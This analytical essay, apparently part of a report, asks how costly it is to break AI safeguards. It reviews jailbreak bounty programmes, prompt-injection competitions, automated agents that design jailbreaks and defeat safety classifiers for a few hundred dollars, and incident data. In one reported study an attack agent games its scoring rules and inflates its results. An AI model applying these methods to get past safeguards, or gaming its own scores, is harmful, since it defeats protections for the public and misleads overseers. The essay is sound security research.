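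For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also changed the tests by raising the top prize to $35,000, replacing half of the questions and giving testers sample questions with the marking scheme. The extra help should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones.

Discovery times also need careful interpretation because they omit testers who gave up. Testers reported an average of 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design, and the only one against the second system took 100 hours. Suppose one tester succeeds after 20 hours and nine others stop after 80 hours each. The average discovery time is 20 hours, but the group worked 740 hours for one success. To estimate how long a typical tester would need, a study would have to record each of the nine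 as needing *more than* 80 hours.

The strongest evidence against relying on bounty hours, given in a footnote, is that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty for that system produced no jailbreak that answered every question about as fully as an unprotected model would. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated attack on the best-defended systems.

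### Attempts, and how success is spread

Counting attempts avoids the need to estimate hours, but researchers must decide which attempts to include. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports results from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which people tried to make language models disobey their instructions. Of the prompts entered in the competition, 83.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 7.7 per cent of the much larger number tried in an open practice area. People mostly submitted prompts that had already worked, so the competition rate reflects the reuse of known attacks more than the effort of finding them. The practice rate is closer to a measure of that effort.

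*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a prompt-injection competition on 13 models in which 464 people held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions. Of these submissions, 8,648 (12.8 per cent) succeeded, or one for every 31 chats. The organisers removed duplicates only if the texts were identical, so an attack that someone found once and reworded 20 times could count as 20 successes.

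Most attempts in the invited programme would have failed even without a defence. Sharma and colleagues ran a tenth of the programme's queries on a model with no safety training. Only about 16 per cent produced an answer with enough detail, probably because testers had disguised their questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the same thing. The classifiers clearly helped, since the rate with both was 0.5 per cent.

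A disguise can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with ordinary science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Counting attempts or hours doesn't measure this loss of accuracy, which would be especially serious for someone who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

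The share of participants who succeed is only a rough measure of how rare the necessary skill is. In Anthropic's public challenge, 4 out of 339 people succeeded, or 1.2 per cent. However, the chart of results shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total apparently leaves out everyone who tried it and failed, and the true share was probably lower. The share also depends on persistence, because some people worked all week and others stopped after an hour.

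The published results of these competitions don't compare novices with experts. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants about their experience, and most of those they invited had attempted jailbreaks before, but the paper breaks down the results by report, tester and question, not by experience. The 2026 competition averaged about 19 successes per participant, but a few specialists could have produced most of them, or hundreds of amateurs could have produced a few each. The *HackAPrompt* winners' accounts suggest that specialists had an advantage, since some teams built their own software to share prompts and test them in bulk.

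Success also depends on the task and the timing. *HackAPrompt* participants solved nine of ten challenges within days and never solved the tenth. In the invited programme, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers a month-long competition with 44 scenarios, warns that OpenAI's o3 may look weaker than it was because it joined late. By then participants had presumably developed attacks on the other models that they could try on it. The attack success rate against a model in a competition may therefore partly reflect what attackers had already learned from attacking other models.

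### Prize money

By Schechter's reasoning, an unclaimed prize suggests that a successful attack costs more than the prize, and a claimed one shows that it costs no more. Nobody earned the full $15,000 in the invited programme, and a team won $20,000 for a universal jailbreak in the public challenge. These results do not establish that a universal jailbreak cost between $15,000 and $20,000, because the programme and the challenge used different questions, and the winners may have started before Anthropic announced the prize on the third day.

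The invited programme paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. That leaves about $19 for each estimated hour, or between $12 and $28 across the interval for total hours. Skilled security testers could probably earn more elsewhere, so many participants must have been motivated partly by curiosity, reputation or the hope of the top prize. An attacker who had to hire equally skilled people might therefore pay much more than the programme did.

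The rules of a prize also affect what people look for. The invited programme paid for answers that were half as detailed as an unprotected model's, which gave testers little reason to improve them. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the marking, for example with long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This encouraged people to refine attacks that already worked, so the $200 is not an estimate of what the first success cost.

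### From hours to safety

An operator who cites thousands of hours of testing wants to show that real attackers are unlikely to succeed. But testers differ from real attackers, and some of these differences make the hours overstate the effort a real attack would take, while others make them understate it.

Anthropic points out that its public challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated marker told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found. In the invited programme, a tester counted as active only after three blocked requests, and an ordinary user might well lose their account after three blocked requests about nerve gas. A real attacker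 could open more accounts, but none of these tests measured how much that would add to the cost of an attack.

Other differences make the tests harder than real attacks, or leave out the most capable attackers. Anthropic chose the invited testers partly for their ethics, which a language model judged from their applications. Someone who planned to use a jailbreak would have had good reason not to apply, and someone with a buyer for one might have wanted more than $15,000. The public challenge lasted a week, and all four successes came in the last two days. If it had ended after five days, nobody would have answered all the questions.

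Even an accurate estimate of the hours needed to break a model doesn't determine how long the protection will last, because once one person finds an attack, everyone can use it. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists each spend four hours a week attacking a model, find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, and post it. A new one will appear about every six and a half days. If the developer takes two days to repair each one, a working jailbreak will be available for roughly two of those six and a half days. If repairs take a week, one will nearly always be available. At 3,700 hours per jailbreak, a service could be well protected or almost permanently open, depending on the number of attackers and the speed of repair.

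Companies worry about biological misuse largely because a model might give untrained people the abilities of an expert, so the relevant figure is how long novices, rather than experts, would need to develop a jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar one. This is plausible, and many novices might never succeed, but AISI didn't measure it, and multiplying expert hours by some fixed factor would be a guess.

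A jailbreak is also only part of what a novice needs. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats a caution that its measure of success doesn't capture whether the model's information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A better study would give novices and experts the same model and number of hours, let some of each group use published jailbreaks, and have specialists check the answers. It would also include people who gave up in its results. Those results could then show how much protection comes from scarce skill and how much disappears once somebody shares a working attack.

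## What happens to attack cost when AI systems supply the expertise

The difficulty argument depends on the assumption that attackers who lack a skill can't buy, borrow or automate it cheaply. Ready-made tools such as phishing kits had already weakened this assumption, and AI systems may weaken it further because they can write new tools.

An attacker without the skill could run an expert's published tool, ask a general language model for advice, or give the whole job to an AI agent, a language model that can write programs, run them and revise them based on the results. A tool lowers the reuse cost, because an expert has already found the attack. Advice may help a novice learn faster, but the novice still does the work. An agent that designs attacks could lower the discovery cost. That would be the most serious problem for the difficulty argument, because it would also expose new systems,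 for which nobody has published an attack.

### Published tools

AI adds little for attackers where a good tool already exists. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that Metasploit, a standard collection of attack software, contains ready-made exploits for many common vulnerabilities.

However, a tool may work badly on a target it wasn't made for. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates the search for prompt injections against AI assistants. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the search raised the success rate against PIGuard, a screening model, from 6.6 to 14.8 per cent, and against another filter from 21.4 to 36.6 per cent. It had little effect on two other defences. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo did little better than ready-made attacks on a different assistant model, and therefore leaves it out of its stress tests.

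Nasr and colleagues chose their methods to suit each defence and broke PIGuard in 71 per cent of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models, tasks and budgets differed, so skill alone may not explain the gap, but someone who only runs a published tool doesn't gain their judgement about which methods to use.

### Agents against published image defences

Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers, a job that researchers in the field do regularly. The agent gets the defence's source code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The test includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that Google rewrote for a self-study course so that they would be easy to analyse.

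Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent for this task that follows the same four steps a human expert would. The table shows the share of defences it broke with different language models.

| Language model | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
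| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows are from March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added the other two in July, in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. All these models are now old, so the scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

The exercises are based on real defences from the literature, so much of the gap between the columns probably comes from the difficulty of working with messy code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent failed on 40 research implementations. In 20 of them, it never completed the first of the four steps, which is to get the classifier running in a form that its attack code could use. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Without those 16, Claude 3.7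 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31 per cent instead of 21. An old library hinders the attacker but has nothing to do with the merits of the defence, and a model that knew the library better would overcome this obstacle.

Each attempt to break a defence cost an average of only $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, the most expensive model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 13 per cent of the time, so it spent about $4 for each research defence it broke. These figures leave out the work of designing the agent, which evidently mattered, since the general-purpose agents had failed completely.

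Some of the defences already had published attacks, but giving the model the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Experts are still better at breaking defences. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers consider breaking a single defence of this kind too minor to count as a research contribution, yet the best combination of agents failed on 63 per cent of the defences in the research code.

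### Agents that improve on human methods

By 2026 researchers were asking agents to devise new attack methods as well as apply known ones. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) received 33 published methods for attacking language models, the results of each, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. They then proposed, tested and revised their own methods, usually for about 100 rounds.

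The best method from these runs succeeded on 80 per cent of harmful test requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter model whose weights OpenAI has published. The best human method succeeded on 48 per cent. A second, independent run reached 75 per cent, although an appendix gives 40 per cent for the same method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, methods the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time, compared with 82 per cent for the best human method after automatic tuning.

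All of these methods need white-box access, because they use the target's gradients. Each run used five A100 GPUs, and the agents ran on subscriptions costing $20 to $200. One run averaged 19 minutes per experiment. At that pace, 100 experiments would take about 158 GPU-hours and cost about $475 plus the subscription, at the hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. A company could easily afford this, and so could many criminals. An agent on the $20 subscription did about as well as one on the $200 subscription in the basic optimisation test.

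The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one published method instead of 33, its best training loss (a measure of how far the attack was from its goal, where lower is better) was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it had access to the internet. *Claudini* found that the agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas and produced nothing fundamentally new. Their attacks are still a problem for the difficulty argument, because an attack doesn't have to be original to work.

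Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft showed in *AUTORISE* (2026) that an agent could also improve attacks without access to the target's parameters. Their agent repeatedly rewrote a program that generates jailbreaks, and three language models judged the results. They ran it once against four moderately protected models and once against two better-protected ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and kept 200 prompts from each run. For each model, the table compares these prompts with the most successful of eight earlier prompt collections.

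| Target | Best earlier collection | Prompts from the moderate run | Prompts from the harder run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% | 91.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4 | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.0% | 3.0% | 26.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the targets in the moderate run, but neither run had targeted GPT-4.1-mini, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. The comparison somewhat favours the agent. For example, Gautam and colleagues gave one rival method two rounds of improvement per prompt, while the method's developers had used 150. Better protection still made a large difference, since even the harder run's prompts mostly failed on the newest OpenAI models.

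To measure how much the agent's own designs contributed, Gautam and colleagues restricted what it could change in a separate test on GPT-4.1. The average success rate over the last 13 rounds was 46 per cent when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64 per cent when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79 per cent when it could rewrite the whole program. The gain from free rewriting is large, though each condition was run only once and against one model.

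### What AutoRISE cost

The two AutoRISE searches cost an estimated $115.85 in total and took about 15.4 hours. The moderate run cost $41.07 and produced 579 successful jailbreaks, at 7 cents each. The harder run cost $74.78 and produced 258, at 29 cents each. Gautam and colleagues based the estimate on list prices, using an older model's price for two models that had none. Their breakdown has no entry for Claude Code, the coding agent that did the designing, so the full cost was presumably higher.

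The low price made it affordable to keep trying despite poor results. In the harder run, the agent could not consistently get above a 5 per cent success rate for the first 100 of its 150 rounds. It then found better approaches and finished at 10 to 17 per cent. Those 100 rounds cost about $50, at about 50 cents each. A human expert charging by the hour would have cost far more and might well have given up.

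Reusing the prompts was cheaper still, but a prompt worked again only about 29 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43 per cent on o4-mini. Trying all 200 prompts on another model cost $1 to $3, or at most 1.5 cents each, so a user could retry a failed prompt several times for a few cents.

Claudini, by contrast, mainly produces a method, which the attacker has to run again, with the target's gradients, for each new input. In the tests on OpenAI's filter, each attack had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which would probably take one A100 less than an hour. Someone who copies the method avoids the work of discovering it but still needs the hardware, white-box access and enough skill to run it.

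### What $330 pays for

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that bypassed two leading classifier systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. These figures exclude most of the cost of the first success.

The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attacks took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, sent from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The institute also used a manually found jailbreak to get past the refusals of the model behind the classifier, though it describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop.

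| What the attacker starts with | What remains to be done | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| General expertise | Invent the method | Months of research |
| A description and some help | Rebuild the method | Several weeks for a company researcher |
| Working code and usable accounts | Run it against a classifier | $330 or $210, for 660,000 or 800,000 queries |
| The finished jailbreak | Apply it to a new question | No separate figure, but it worked on questions not used in the search |

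The fixed cost F in the break-even formula therefore differs for each of these attackers. The $330 figure applies only to someone who already has the code and the accounts. Someone who has the finished jailbreak has no discovery cost and pays only to reuse it.

The $330 leaves out the human work of developing the automated method, so it would be misleading to compare it with the roughly 3,700 hours that people spent on Anthropic's public challenge to find one universal jailbreak. UK AISI gives no total for that work, but three researchers working full time for four months would have put in about 2,000 hours. The first automated success may therefore have taken nearly as much human effort as that first manual one. But a team that already has the code can attack another classifier, or perhaps a retrained version of the same one, for a few hundred dollars. The developer then gains less from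 repairing each jailbreak, because the attacker can afford to look for another.

Account bans could add far more to the cost than the queries do. If the provider closed an account after 100 flagged requests, and half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $10 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. UK AISI expects standard accounts would probably have been banned, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

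UK AISI has also withheld the code, the attack strings and some details of the method, so an outsider may find it harder to rebuild the method than the company researcher did. This protection is temporary, because another team could work out the missing details, and a capable agent might eventually do so for much less than several weeks' salary.

### Who gains

Defenders can run the same searches, and in some ways they are better placed than attackers. A company has white-box access to its own model, can exempt its testers from bans, and can begin before release. An outsider attacking a closed model can't use *Claudini*'s methods directly, because those methods require the target's gradients. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by agents, which is reasonable given that the test costs a few hundred dollars.

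When a company publishes a model's weights, defenders can no longer limit how long attackers spend studying it. For example, attackers can download OpenAI's filter model and study it on their own computers, without sending any queries to an operator who uses it to screen requests. The operator can still detect attacks when they arrive.

Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. UK AISI warns that better classifiers alone may not stop its method, because it is a general way to search for jailbreaks, not a single jailbreak that a developer can patch. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed specific countermeasures since learning of the method.

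Automation therefore probably helps companies that test early, control access to their models and can repair them quickly. It is worse for operators whose only protection was attackers' lack of skill. Small firms that install someone else's model may be in this position, since they often can't retrain it, even if they can afford to test it.

### What has been shown about novices

Experts built all of these systems. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into steps for their agent. The Claudini team supplied the library of methods and the scoring program. Gautam and colleagues wrote the initial attack program, which included nine techniques, and put hints about well-protected models in the agent's instructions. UK AISI invented the method that its software carried out. The experiments show that automation can greatly extend an expert's work, but none tested whether a novice could get the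 same results.

They also did not test how much a general model's advice helps a novice. In the nearest experiment, Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work after every five actions and suggest what to do next, and the success rate fell. This is weak evidence about novices, who may use advice better than that agent did, but it is a reason not to assume that advice always helps.

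Judging whether an attack has worked may be one of the harder parts for a novice. In one of the Claudini runs, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring rules, for example by reusing its previous best answer as a starting point. The reported training score improved dramatically, but the attacks did not work on new requests. Unlike an expert, a novice might not know to check this and might believe the score. Gautam and colleagues had a similar problem with a published marking scheme. Only about two-thirds of the answers it counted as harmful were harmful according to human labels. Rewriting the scheme raised that share to 91 per cent.

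UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and less time and may struggle to implement the institute's method. This is a reasonable aim, and most novices would plausibly fail on their own, since a company researcher needed weeks to rebuild the method. But a novice with working code would not have to rebuild it.

People can also copy most of what the experts contributed. The Claudini team has released its attacks and evaluation code, and Gautam and colleagues plan to release their benchmarks and code. Someone could publish an agent packaged with a sound scoring program and clear instructions, which a novice could then run. The novice would still need money, accounts and, for some methods, the model's weights, but would need much less of the expertise that went into building the package.

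## What attackers of deployed systems do

The best evidence for the difficulty argument comes from deployed systems. Researchers can break most machine learning defences, but the attackers whom companies catch tend to use much simpler methods. An operator may reasonably doubt that it is worth paying to stop techniques that hardly any attackers seem to use.

### Spam, phishing and an evasion contest

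Apruzzese and colleagues, most of whom work in industry, describe three cases, one of which is Facebook's defence against spam. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers. Facebook checks whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether the account behaves like a spammer's (for instance by posting unusually fast), and only then what the post contains.

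Most research papers on evading spam detectors cover only attacks on a content classifier like the one in the last layer, and assume the attacker can see its verdict on as many inputs as he likes. Facebook's check for scripts blocks rapid repeated queries, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him. This may explain why real spammers don't study the classifier closely. The case describes the design of the layers but doesn't show how much spam they stop.

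The second case is a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to recognise phishing. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to mislead the detector. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

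The phishers behind the 100 pages used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other elements on 20, and left out the name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues can't prove that nobody computed a gradient, because they can rarely tell from a finished page how the phisher made it, but they think it unlikely, given that simpler methods worked.

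The third case is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages without changing how they looked. A page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Measured in queries, the winners' attack took the least effort. But the winning team of two made its last submission on day 42, while the person who came third had finished by day 12. In person-days, the winners took about seven times as long, though they spent part of that time waiting to see how others did. Their method depended on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, which a professional phisher may well have.

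Academic research has concentrated on other targets. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63 per cent of the papers ran their tests on images, 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20 per cent tested a real system. High success rates in such papers are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks on a phishing filter succeed.

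### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) use this kind of evidence to argue, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which are built to withstand misleading inputs.

Their argument starts with cost. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the normal model has accuracy A, the robust one has accuracy A − z, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when

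z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

When both kinds of error cost the same, this becomes z = pA. In their example, the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. They acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. The formula gives these limits on how much accuracy a company should be willing to lose, again starting from 95 per cent:

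| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.94 points |

The decision therefore depends on how common and how costly attacks are, and the formula can't supply either figure.

The argument also assumes that most kinds of attack are rare. Raff and colleagues consider poisoning, theft of models or data, and evasion, each by attackers with full, partial or minimal knowledge. They class only evasion with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic. Attackers with full knowledge probably have easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Stealing a model is seldom cheaper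 than building one, and poisoning often fails even in tests that favour the attacker.

Raff and colleagues based these ratings on their judgement, not on counts of attacks. The claim about full knowledge also doesn't hold for models with published weights. Raff and colleagues argue that partial knowledge is a serious handicap, citing experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time and those with full knowledge succeeded 100 per cent of the time. But an attacker who succeeds a third of the time has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts.

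The last premise is that companies can manage the remaining risk more cheaply outside the model. They can sign labelled data cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected, restrict who may use the model, and retrain it every few months so that old attacks stop working. They can also have people check a random sample of predictions to help estimate p. If experts checked 3,000 predictions and found no attacks, p would probably be below 0.1 per cent, provided they could recognise an attack.

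Raff and colleagues test their advice on eight published cases. In the case with the largest loss, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and collected $77 million on fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or registration in person, which would probably have worked better than a more robust face recogniser. The case fits their view that specialised attacks are rare, but it also shows that simple attacks on machine learning can be very costly.

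In another case, people could take apart an antivirus product, learn which files it trusted, and add text from those files to malware. Raff and colleagues agree that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

Schneier, in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), likewise expects most attackers to target the surrounding software. Researchers can put stickers on a stop sign to make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit, but someone who hacked into the system could just swap the two labels. He compares this with encryption, which attackers mostly bypass because everything around it is weaker. But he also points out that misleading a model is much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, because it only means using the system in an unintended way. It may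 also scale better, since hackers have to work on one computer at a time.

### What practitioners expect

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them cybersecurity companies, for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". When asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose misleading inputs.

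These answers are weak evidence that attacks were rare, because most of the organisations might not have noticed one. Only five said they had a working knowledge of the subject. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their systems.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners how likely an attack on their AI systems was within the next 12 months. About half (49.6 per cent) rated it low or very low, and 17.2 per cent rated it high or very high. In the same survey, 17.3 per cent said that someone had already circumvented one of their systems.

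When Grosse and colleagues asked for details, only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Three reported evasion, but two of those cases were errors by self-driving cars that may not have involved an attacker. Two reported poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. This took access but hardly any technical skill. Signing the data afterwards would not have helped, since the labels were already wrong.

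Another participant had seen users try different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then tell others what they found. Even people without specialist skills could find attacks this way, and others could reuse them.

Practitioners who knew more about attacks on machine learning were also more worried about them. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who worry about attacks may read more about them. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests instead that concern was low because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. If so, practitioners were right not to worry much, but only as long as access stayed limited.

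The 2026 studies are smaller and suggest more concern. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. But those vulnerabilities were not necessarily attacked, and the researchers recruited partly at a cybersecurity conference. They also surveyed 15 students about teaching exercises, which has no bearing on how likely attacks are.

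*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 people who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. The interviewers deliberately left prompt injection and poisoning off their list of risks to discuss, but many participants raised them anyway and were strongly concerned. One said that hackers go where the data is, and that most data now passes through a language model. Participants supported their concern partly with demonstrations they had heard about. One had found a real weakness in an AI assistant that exposed every employee's salary, but it came from an incorrect setting and could be exploited without any special technique.

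Practitioners seem to have become more worried since 2020, but the studies asked different people different questions. None measured how often attacks happened.

### Incident databases in 2025 and 2026

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, in August 2022. Only two of its more than 1,600 reports matched "evasion", and six matched "adversarial machine learning". By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These include fatal car accidents and wrongful arrests, so the growth doesn't show that attacks have become more common. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 of the database's incidents from 2019 to 2025 and found that unreliable outputs and bias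 were the most frequent failures.

A more recent catalogue covers AI agents, which can act on a user's files and accounts and so give attackers more to gain. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Evidence | Incidents | What they involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in actual use | 72 | 62 had no attacker; 2 were prompt injection |
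| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | 89 | 88 had an attacker; 76 were prompt injection |
| Developers' own evaluations | 28 | No separate breakdown |
| Attack campaigns in threat reports | 10 | No separate breakdown |

Prompt injection made up 85 per cent of the demonstrations but less than 3 per cent of the cases of actual harm. The most common actual harm was data loss, usually with no attacker involved. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The smaller rise may reflect more research, since 88 of the 109 incidents with an attacker were demonstrations.

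This is good evidence that agents' own mistakes have so far caused more of the recorded harm than attackers have. It is also consistent with *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which contrasts the extensive academic literature on attacks against AI systems with the few documented cases in operation. But only ten cases of actual harm involved an attacker, which is too few to estimate how often each type of attack occurs.

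Much larger totals can overstate the number of attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a collection of 7,714 "incidents" involving language models. Of the 6,639 with a usable label, 6,297 come from public databases of software vulnerabilities. These databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so the total is not a count of attacks.

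### Plain pretexts and specialised techniques

A test of the difficulty argument for language models should look at how attackers got past the safeguards. A user whose request for malware is refused might claim to be a security student, a pretext anyone could think of. Another user might run software that tries thousands of altered prompts until one works. If nearly all successful attackers used pretexts, the safeguards would be failing against people with no special skill, and the rarity of advanced techniques would be little reassurance.

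The incident catalogues don't separate simple attacks from those that took long effort. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* classifies incidents by root cause, and its "prompt injection" category covers both an ordinary sentence hidden in a web page and text that took weeks to develop. The two prompt injections that did harm in actual use could have been either kind. The 100 phishing pages are the closest thing to a count by technique, but they date from 2022 and concern an image classifier.

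AI developers are better placed to find out what attackers do, because they can examine the conversations of accounts they close for misuse. For each case, a threat-intelligence report could state whether the user asked outright, used a pretext, copied a published jailbreak or developed a new one. The report would also need to count the attempts that the safeguards stopped, because successes alone can make a method that rarely works look like the more serious weakness. Suppose 90 successful attackers used a pretext and 10 used a specialised technique. If 9,000 people had tried a pretext and 20 had tried the technique, the pretext would have worked 1 per cent of the time and the technique 50 per cent.

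### From few observed attacks to low risk

Inferring that the risk is low because few advanced attacks have been observed has several problems. The most basic is that attackers have no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works. The 100 pages do not show whether the phishers who blurred logos were unable to mount a more advanced attack or did not need to.

Suppose a phisher earns $100 from each success. A simple trick costs him $10 per page and works 30 per cent of the time, while a specialised one costs $50 and works 60 per cent of the time. He uses the simple trick because its average profit is $20 per page, compared with $10 for the specialised one. The defender then improves the filter and halves the simple trick's success rate, which cuts its profit to $5, so the phisher switches to the specialised trick. His profit per page has halved, but twice as many of his pages now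 get through. An operator could safely ignore the specialised trick while nobody used it, but not after improving the filter.

Spammers adapted in a similar way when they moved their text into pictures. Raff and colleagues accept that if a company improves only its conventional security and the accuracy of its models, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route. They write that companies should therefore include robustness in their long-term plans.

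Skilled attacks are also harder to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues drew their phishing sample from pages the detector was uncertain about. In the 2021 contest, the best teams got all seven detectors to classify phishing pages as harmless with high confidence. If a real phisher did that to the commercial detector, the page would probably never reach an analyst, so it would not be among the 9,174. The study is therefore good evidence about attacks that partly fail, but much weaker evidence about attacks that fully succeed.

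If a company detects skilled attacks less often than simple ones, its records can greatly understate the share of attacks that are skilled. Suppose it notices half of all simple attacks and one in twenty skilled ones, and records 98 simple attacks and 2 skilled ones. The true numbers would be about 196 and 40, so skilled attacks would make up 17 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent.

Many attacks that victims notice may never become public. The AI Incident Database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). A bank that quietly reimburses customers after someone fools its fraud detector has little reason to submit a report. Grosse and colleagues' anonymous survey avoids some of this reluctance, and it found cases that had not been in the news. But almost a third of the people who reported a circumvention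 described it too vaguely to tell what had happened, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality.

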